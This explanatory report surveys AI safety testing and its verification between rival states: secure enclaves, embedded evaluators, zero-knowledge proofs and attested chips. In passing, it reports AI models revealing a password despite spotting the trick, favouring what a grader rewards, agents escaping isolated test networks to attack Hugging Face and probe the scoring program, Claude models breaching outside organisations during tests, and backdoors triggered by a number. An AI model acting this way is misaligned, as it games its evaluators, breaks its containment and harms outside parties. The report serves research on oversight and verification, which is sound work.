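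Reasoning text helps with this. When OpenAI tried to trick Claude Opus 4 into revealing a password, the model's reasoning sometimes named the type of attack. In one case, the reasoning identified the trick and concluded that the model should return an empty reply, but the model then gave the password away. A tester who saw only the answer would have assumed that the model had missed the trick. But the model also writes the reasoning text, which may leave out whatever determined the answer.

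Hidden faults are even harder to find. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so a tester who tried a million of them would have a 1 per cent chance of finding the right one. A tester with access to the training data might find the planted examples much sooner. Examining the model's internal activity might also help, though nobody can yet guarantee it.

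Other risks depend more on the company than on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious damage while the developer is using it internally, long before release. The damage also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how it responds to a warning. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

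That argument is partly about timing. A developer could give testers an interface to a half-trained model, and they might find the bad tendency without looking inside it. They would need to test several versions, though, because some problems develop gradually. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what the user had asked for. A single test at the end of training would show the tendency but not when it began.

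### Inside a secure enclave

An enclave is meant to let a tester run code on a model's weights without seeing them, while keeping the test questions from the developer. It relies on a chip with secret numbers built in at the factory. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If anyone changes that software before it is loaded, the fingerprint changes too.

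In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, a test goes roughly as follows.

1. One side rents and starts the computer. The only extra power this gives it is the power to switch the computer off.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint against the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The tester sends the questions and the scoring code. Either can supply a dummy version first, so that the other can write code that fits.
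4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. A side may black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only listed operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The computer runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal of such a test by the non-profit OpenMined, with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. The participants replaced the real secrets with public stand-ins, using GPT-2, a small model, for Claude and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and they spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code.

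*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested a real Google DeepMind model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite, in 2026 with confidential questions that Google could not see. The AI-auditing non-profit AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar subjects. The other tester, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so in this pilot the tester saw more than an overall score.

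Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, because they were testing whether the method worked. It mostly did, but they report several gaps. Google's engineers could not rebuild all of the model's code from public components in the time available, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect everything that ran in the enclave.

The more serious gap is that Google had several roles in the pilot. It owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't work together against them, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. There is no sign that Google misused its position, but a rival government would probably not accept this arrangement. The 2024 rehearsal avoided the problem by running on Microsoft's cloud.

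Large models pose another difficulty. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 14 of these chips just to store them. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and according to the 2024 write-up, the timing of this traffic could reveal details of the model's design.

Both pilots also used black-box testing, in which testers ask the model questions and collect its answers. The design could allow deeper tests because the tester's code runs next to the weights. For example, a tester might submit a program that records the model's internal activity while it answers and returns one number for how strongly a pattern associated with lying appears. The developer would have to make sure that the returned numbers did not reveal details of the model. The design suits a fixed test much better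 than exploratory research, in which one result suggests the next experiment. If every change to the code took 28 minutes to approve, twenty changes would take more than nine hours.

Governments are nonetheless interested in this kind of testing. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the developer's secrets and the data's owner.

### Outside evaluators in the company's offices

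In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, calling it "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Such evaluators can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it, so they could close several of the gaps that a test of the finished model leaves.

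Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR may publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

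Anthropic withholds customer data, conversations with its lawyers and, in general, the architecture of its models. It worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the architecture, but says it may share details when there is a strong enough reason. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

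OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce also studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the task, the four may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things.

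| Evaluator | Host | Size or length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
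| METR | OpenAI | Not given | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not given | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's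 pledge.

The rules about conversations matter more since the firings at OpenAI in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators learn less from employees who are afraid to speak, as Balesni said former colleagues now were.

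Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers can tell whether "we found no problem" means that Apollo looked everywhere or only where OpenAI allowed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific claims. A developer might claim, for example, that it monitors all internal use of its best model, and the evaluators would try to prove the claim false.

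How to fund embedded evaluators and keep them independent is unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should do this job, and it is hard to disagree. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

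Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and write the contracts, while a bank does not choose its examiners.

Embedded evaluators can still find much of what black-box tests miss. They can compare versions of a model during training, review behaviour that its monitors flagged and ask an engineer what happened. But they would struggle to detect a company determined to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence for audits and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest. They recommend the second level for the leading developers, which involves more internal access and less reliance on the company's word. Only the highest level would rule out serious deception by the company, and they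 consider the top two not yet feasible.

### Tests that reached real systems

A model whose weights stay on the developer's servers can still act on other computers. In a test of hacking ability, it sends commands to computers that are supposed to form a closed practice network. In 2026, several of these networks turned out to be open.

The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's tests. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. More than half of the agents joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

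Anthropic blamed the Claude break-ins it disclosed in July on an outside evaluator's mistake. They happened in tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, by the news agency Anadolu, reported that three Claude models were involved and that a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems. So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic's contractor proved a reliable host. The UK institute has been tightening the security of its own tests, and on 1 October it described recent changes and the work that remained.

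Testers usually switch off the safeguards for this kind of test, so a mistake in the network exposes outsiders to a more dangerous model than any customer can use. An international body that hosted the practice network would need round-the-clock staff who could cut the connection, and a direct line to the developer, which can stop the model. If the developer hosted everything, one team could cut the connection and stop the model, but the developer would also see the test. An enclave without an outside connection might solve this for small tests. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model altered its own test environment. But the fingerprint describes the software as it was loaded, so it might not show that a model had exploited a flaw while the software was running.

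Someone also has to pay for the damage. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That case concerns a developer's own test, but if a contractor's error released a developer's model, the victim could reasonably blame either the contractor or the developer. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so if one ran the test, the developer could be the only party a victim could sue.

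Before lending a model with its safeguards off, a developer would be sensible to settle by contract who is responsible for keeping the practice network closed. The simplest rule would give that responsibility to whoever controls the network, with insurance to cover a failure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to protect good-faith auditors from legal action without leaving a gap in liability, and to require auditors to follow good practice in return. Under such a rule, a tester would have some protection only if it had followed the agreed isolation checks.

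### Testers from the rival country

Of these cases, the only ones that paired an American developer with a Chinese tester, or the reverse, involved models that were already public. The table's entries are therefore judgements about what companies would probably accept under present conditions.

| Arrangement | American developer, Chinese tester | Chinese developer, American tester |
|---|---|---|
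| Interface | Conceivable for a released model, unlikely before release | Already possible for released models, unlikely before release |
| Shared test run by the developer | Likely if the test is public | Likely if the test is public |
| Rivals testing each other | Unlikely | Possible for released models |
| Secure enclave | Conceivable for a fixed set of approved questions | Difficult while the enclave depends on American chips |
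| Embedded evaluators | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Americans can already download and test most leading Chinese models, but a Chinese tester would need Anthropic's consent to test Claude. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude, so it would be wary of giving Chinese testers an account, especially for an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

An enclave addresses some of these worries because the tester never has an open-ended conversation with the model. American staff could read the scoring code and agree in advance that the enclave would release only total scores. But they could not read the questions, and might reasonably refuse to run a secret list of hacking tasks from a Chinese institute. A Chinese developer using an enclave like the one in the 2026 pilot, which depended on Intel and Nvidia chips, would be trusting its closed weights to American manufacturers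 that answer to the American government.

Embedded evaluators get the most access, but embedding is the least promising arrangement for rivals. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from METR. A Chinese evaluator embedded at an American developer would also be subject to the American rules on deemed exports. A Chinese developer would have similar trouble with its own government if it gave an American evaluator its training records.

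Testers from a third country look more acceptable. Singapore's institute has already tested a Google model without seeing the weights or revealing its questions. American and Chinese scientists could agree on a public method, and Singaporean testers could write the secret questions and run them on models from both countries. Each developer would still want its own government's permission. Beijing might also object to the institute's membership in the international testing network, which does not include China.

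## Proving to a rival that the test was honest

Suppose Singapore's testers gave the same secret questions to an American and a Chinese model and published both sets of scores. The American and Chinese governments could each still doubt the other's result. Because the weights stay with the developer, an outsider cannot check whether the model that answered is the one on sale, whether the developer ran every test it promised, or whether it reported every score.

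Verifying safety tests has already been difficult between countries that trust each other. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance, which a rival government would have even less reason to trust.

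*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how the two countries could check such claims. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, three days before the next round of government talks was due. Its twelve authors, who include Americans and Chinese, draw lessons from past cooperation and ask how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A claim like "these weights gave these answers to these 5,000 questions" is much more useful than "we test our models responsibly", which nobody can check.

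The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The names suggest that the approaches rely on human inspectors, mathematics and data-centre equipment respectively. The table sorts mechanisms that various groups have built or proposed on that basis.

| Approach | Examples | What it can help to show | State in late 2026 |
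|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Audits, interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Whether staff ran tests that they did not report | In use, but with evaluators whom the developer chose |
| Proof-based | Fingerprints of weights, zero-knowledge proofs | That particular weights produced a particular answer | Prototypes on open-weight models |
| Infrastructure-based | Attested chips, secure enclaves, network recorders | What software ran, and what data went in and out | Attested chips on sale, network recorders still in research |

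### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a number that a program calculates from a file. It is commonly 32 bytes long, however large the model. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work out the weights from the fingerprint. A developer that publishes the fingerprint therefore commits itself to one set of weights without revealing them.

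An honest test could then go as follows.

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of the weights and of the filters and hidden instructions around them.
2. The testing body sends its questions.
3. The developer runs the test, logs every question, answer and setting, and publishes a fingerprint of the log.
4. The testers choose entries from the log and check that the committed weights produced those answers.
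5. After the model goes on sale, the testers open an ordinary account and check some of the answers they get there.

The order of the first two steps stops a developer from trying the questions on many versions of a model and submitting the best one. The last step addresses doubts about whether customers get the model the testers saw. As *AViD Workshop 2026* points out, test results may no longer be valid once a developer modifies the model, so each update would need a new fingerprint and perhaps a new test. In the GPT-5.5 case, a fingerprint of the weights alone might not have helped, because OpenAI could change the filters without changing the weights.

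A fingerprint does not show which model answered the questions. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a cautious model and use a different model for the test. The testers can check for this by re-running some of the questions, asking for a mathematical proof or relying on a chip that reports what it ran.

### Checking 150 runs

Re-running means giving the committed weights a logged question again and comparing the new answer with the old one. Amodo Design, a verification company, is developing a version of this for data centres, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). The computer that repeats the work needs the weights, so a closed model would have to be re-run at the developer's site or inside an enclave.

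The testers can repeat a random sample of the logged runs instead of all of them. If 2 per cent of the runs are false, the chance that 150 random checks find at least one false run is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. A sample of 150 works about as well for a log of ten million runs as for one of ten thousand.

A developer that cheats less often is much harder to catch. If only one run in 1,000 is false, 150 checks have a 14 per cent chance of finding one, and the testers would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. Yet a few false runs may be enough to change a model's danger rating. If the rating depends on ten hacking tasks, for example, hiding two successes could change it. The testers should therefore check every run that could affect the verdict and a random sample of the rest.

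The developer must not know in advance which runs the testers will check. Two rival governments could choose them together. Each would pick a secret number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that neither could change its number after seeing the other's. Both would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the runs.

The calculation also assumes that repeating an honest run always gives the same answer. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many customers' requests the server processes together. A tiny difference occasionally changes a word, and the rest of the answer then changes. If 1 per cent of honest runs failed to match for this reason, 150 checks of an honest log would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch.

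If the testers objected only after five mismatches, they would wrongly accuse an honest developer about 2 per cent of the time, but they would have a less than even chance of catching a developer that falsified 2 per cent of its runs. It would be better to remove the false alarms. If the log records the hardware, software version, random settings and number of requests processed together, the testers can recreate those conditions and should normally get exactly the same answer.

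### Runs that never reach the log

None of this works unless the log is complete. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 runs, 200 of which reveal a dangerous ability, and leaves those 200 out of the log. The remaining 9,800 entries are all true, so the testers could re-run every one of them without finding anything wrong.

Testers who supply the questions will notice if an answer is missing. They may not notice tests that the developer designed itself or a rehearsal it ran in private. Each entry in a log can include a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that later deletions can be detected, but this does not reveal a run that nobody recorded.

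*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is difficult to verify a claim that covers every use of a model, for much the same reason. The most promising solution it finds is to keep the weights in a few monitored places, secure enough to stop the developer's own staff from using them elsewhere. RAND's advice on preventing theft also favours keeping few copies and monitoring them closely, so a developer that follows it would already have done some of this work.

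A rival could not find a private rehearsal of the test by looking for the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis suggesting that an outsider could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but a model with 400 billion weights can run on eight of them. It is much easier to prove that one test took place than to prove that no others did. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this problem an asymmetric burden of proof.

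New questions make rehearsal less useful because the developer can't practise on them. The best evidence about the developer's own undisclosed tests may come from people who worked on them. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes legal protection for whistleblowers among its proposed mechanisms and argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* expects low-tech methods to be critical if countries need verification soon. But these methods depend on employees being willing to talk to foreigners about their employer.

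### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a calculation without seeing the secret numbers in it, here the model's weights. The developer's program converts the model's calculation into equations that describe a curve. If any step is wrong, the curve differs from the correct one. Two different curves of degree one million can meet at no more than a million points, so a program compares them at one point chosen at random from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A false calculation has about one chance in 3 × 10³² of passing. The developer's program adds random numbers to what it discloses so that the comparison reveals nothing about the weights. Real systems combine many such comparisons.

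In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify published test scores. The developer would run the test, prove that the model produced each answer, and combine the proofs into a certificate. Anyone could then confirm the score without access to the weights.

The main difficulty was the extra computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) described as enormous in early 2025. That year, Qu, Sun and colleagues reported in *zkGPT* that proving a calculation by GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, took a little over 20 seconds.

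FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare, is much faster. The researchers tested it on Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On a single H100, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical paper.

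Most of the other times in the table come from a comparison in *Sable* (2026), which also presents its own system. The table's times were measured on different machines, so they give only a rough idea of progress.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 21.8 seconds in total | Very small model |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | About 0.4 seconds a token | Approximates some steps |
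| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 51 seconds a token | Too slow for a large test |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | About 0.015 to 0.024 seconds a token | Does not yet keep the weights secret |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 0.009 seconds a token | No more than 1,024 tokens at a time |

FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to prepare a model, after which it can prove roughly 16 million requests. Proving a sample of 150 requests of 1,024 tokens each would then take about 23 minutes, and the testers could check those proofs in about 43 minutes on a computer without AI chips. Proving a whole test of 50,000 such requests would take one H100 five and a half days. A developer could easily afford that, but proving every answer it sells would probably be too expensive, because proofs took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the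 same text with ordinary software.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger problem than the cost. It allows a short question and answer, but a model carrying out a cyberattack may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Longer texts are difficult because a language model compares each token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This part of the computation, known as attention, is hard to prove in several systems. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation one layer at a time, identifies attention as its main bottleneck. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system designed to prove claims about training, one step of attention takes 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time at 512 tokens.

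FlashProve also proves a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. It uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring next token, whereas commercial services use decimals and often pick at random from the most likely tokens. When researchers compared 192 stored answers from an ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick with the whole-number version's choices, none matched at every token, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A check that tolerates some differences gives weaker assurance.

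A developer using FlashProve in an international test would have to run the whole-number version of its model for the testers. A rival could then ask whether that version behaves like the one it sells, the doubt the proof was supposed to settle. The developer could sell the whole-number version too, but Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

The checking software can also contain mistakes. The team wrote one checker in Lean, a language for formal mathematical proofs, and a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system, so outsiders would have to compare them by hand. All the code is public, so Chinese engineers can at least do this themselves.

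Faster methods give up some secrecy or certainty. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) fingerprints the intermediate numbers in a calculation and reveals a small random part for checking. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM on a model with seven billion weights. But each check reveals some of the weights, so the method is poorly suited to closed models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to prove a single step of the same model about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method, but with weaker guarantees.

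### Whether China would trust an American chip

Attested chips, which sign a secure enclave's report on its software, are much closer to ordinary use than zero-knowledge proofs. In June 2025, Anthropic sketched one arrangement with the security company Pattern Labs, which it presented as early research. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes how a security chip in this arrangement measures each stage as a server starts, and a separate computer releases cryptographic keys only if the measurements match.

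Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips already support protected computing of this kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them adequate for less sensitive work on a limited scale, but thinks highly sensitive work would need serious investment in data-centre security. One reason is physical access. According to noze, Nvidia does not claim that the H100's protection withstands sophisticated physical attacks. An ordinary business may accept that, because it mostly worries about hackers and careless staff at its cloud provider. In a test between rivals, the organisation under suspicion may own the building and have months alone with the chip. A state that extracted the chip's secret signing key could sign false reports.

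China would have a further reason for doubt, because a Chinese checker would have to believe that an American company had not helped an American developer fake a report. A Chinese developer that used American chips to prove its honesty might also fear that the chips could leak information or stop working on Washington's orders. Free Times reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology and cites an episode in 2025 when Nvidia faced criticism after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. This is only one newspaper's account, but the fear is reasonable. American officials would presumably have the same doubts about a report signed by a Huawei chip.

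In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that American institutions mostly set the standards for judging American models and that outsiders can't easily tell who carried out an assessment. A report signed by an American chip would do little to answer this complaint.

Two proposals are designed to work without a processor that both countries trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. If a tap records a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, inspectors can later check the developer's log against those records for missing entries. Each country could build its own tap, and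 a device that only copies and fingerprints data should be easier to inspect than an AI chip. However, this method does not cover data centres without taps.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem more neatly, because a false proof fails the check no matter which chip produced it. Chinese testers could check an American developer's proof on a Chinese processor, using software they had written themselves. They would not need advanced hardware, since FlashProve's checker takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. This kind of verification may therefore be the easiest for both governments to trust, although it currently works only for short texts.

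### Secrets and evasion

Verification can expose secrets, because inspectors want to see as much as possible to catch cheating, and the same access would help a spy. The Oxford researchers call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

Lawfare argues that cryptography can largely avoid this, because one side can prove a result without showing the private data behind it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes future hardware that could confirm that a model met a required safety score without revealing the score itself.

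The reply is convincing for the weights but not yet for everything else, because FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture. Anthropic generally withholds its architecture even from the METR team working in its offices, so it would have to show a foreign checker more than it shows them. Anthropic also warns that the time needed to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Sending every proof after the same fixed time might prevent this, if that time were long enough for the slowest proof.

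Evasion is harder to rule out. Free Times notes that neither attested chips nor re-running can detect secret training in a hidden data centre, and that both depend on some cooperation from the inspected organisation. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty that limited training, but it matters less for a claim about one test, because a hidden data centre does not help a developer falsify answers from weights it has already committed to. A country could still submit its commercial models honestly and keep a more dangerous one for its armed forces.

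The usual response is to combine methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, and Free Times mentions interviews and intelligence work alongside hardware security and network monitoring. If each of six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a deception, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it about 1.6 per cent of the time. The real risk would be higher, because a government that directed the deception could weaken several layers at once by coaching staff and preparing false records.

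Researchers are more optimistic about this than the American government. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the Oxford report estimates that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions. Free Times reports that the US government does not consider the tools mature enough for an international treaty. These views are compatible because few countries have made that effort. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo would benefit if the government agreed. Shih and colleagues want research on verification that the US and China can both trust, with more testing and involvement from public authorities and companies.

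Better tools would still leave some political questions open. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do. It does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after one side detects a violation. A failed check might mean that a developer swapped the model, or only that an engineer installed the wrong software version. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how long the developer has to explain, who may inspect the equipment and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

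## Shared compute and joint research that use no closed model

A joint body could avoid most disputes about whether tests were run honestly by studying only models that nobody needs to protect. It would buy its own chips, download open-weight models or train small ones, and publish its findings. A Chinese scientist who doubted an American result could run the same files on a Chinese computer, without a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted chip. The body's value would depend on whether rivals can safely do this research together, whether good open-weight models keep appearing, and how far the findings apply to closed models.

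### What rivals can safely study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the dangers of different kinds of joint work. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford and RAND, but nobody from a Chinese institution.

They consider four things a government might fear. Joint research could make AI more capable in general, since some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers may need to know where a country's networks are weak to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack would do. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

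| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

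Protocols are the best candidate for joint work because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident without giving anyone access to a model. The main hazard is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used standards bodies to favour their own interests.

Research on verification is nearly as suitable, because the two sides can agree beforehand on what a tool may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A partner might still plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

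Evaluations are riskier because the techniques that improve a model's performance in a test can also make the model more useful. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. Tests for weapons-related abilities can also draw on knowledge that governments guard. A joint test of whether models produce false or biased content would avoid most of these problems.

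Shared chips belong to the infrastructure category, which has the worst ratings. A partner could use them to train a harmful model, although the other members would have a better chance of noticing than if the partner used its own chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international cluster could also be used to test verification tools.

The paper's ratings are judgements, and they cover only the dangers of each kind of work, without comparing the benefits. Protocols look safe partly because they add little new knowledge, so a body that chose its projects by this table alone might achieve very little. Working only on open-weight models would make joint evaluations safer, since no partner would get special access to a model, but it would not protect the testers' techniques or stop anyone from misusing the chips.

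A useful laboratory could be fairly small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. The American rule of November 2026 lets a data centre offer Chinese companies, without a licence, enough of these chips to hold 21 copies of the model. That many chips would support a good deal of testing and interpretability research, but not the training of a frontier model.

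The laboratory's location could be a bigger difficulty. The Vanguard USA reports that the same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, unless the chips go to an American company that meets reporting requirements. A laboratory in Singapore might therefore need US government approval for its chips, even though it needed nobody's permission to use its models.

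### Open-weight models as common ground

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who study AI governance, argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for American–Chinese cooperation. Researchers anywhere can inspect these models and check them against a standard, so neither country has to trust the other's claims. Both governments also want open models for economic reasons, and a serious attack using one could turn the public in both countries against these models.

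The United States and China have each already tested some open models. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models, and a leading Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of experts that meets regularly and might later write common standards for high-risk open models. They worry that either government could use such standards against the other's companies.

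An American and a Chinese team could test Kimi K3 together without help from its developer, Moonshot. Each team would download the model, and they would compare fingerprints to confirm that they had the same file. They would ask it the same questions, then retrain their copies to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. If their results differed, they could exchange code and find out why.

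The teams would still lack some useful evidence, because Chinese developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the teams suspected a hidden fault, they could not search the data for its cause. But they could practise on faults they had created themselves. One team would train a backdoor into a copy of an open model, and the other would try to find it without being told the trigger.

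The American government has shown less interest in using open models this way. On 4 August 2026 the White House told leading American developers that its new testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework followed an executive order in June that invited companies to submit their best models for review.

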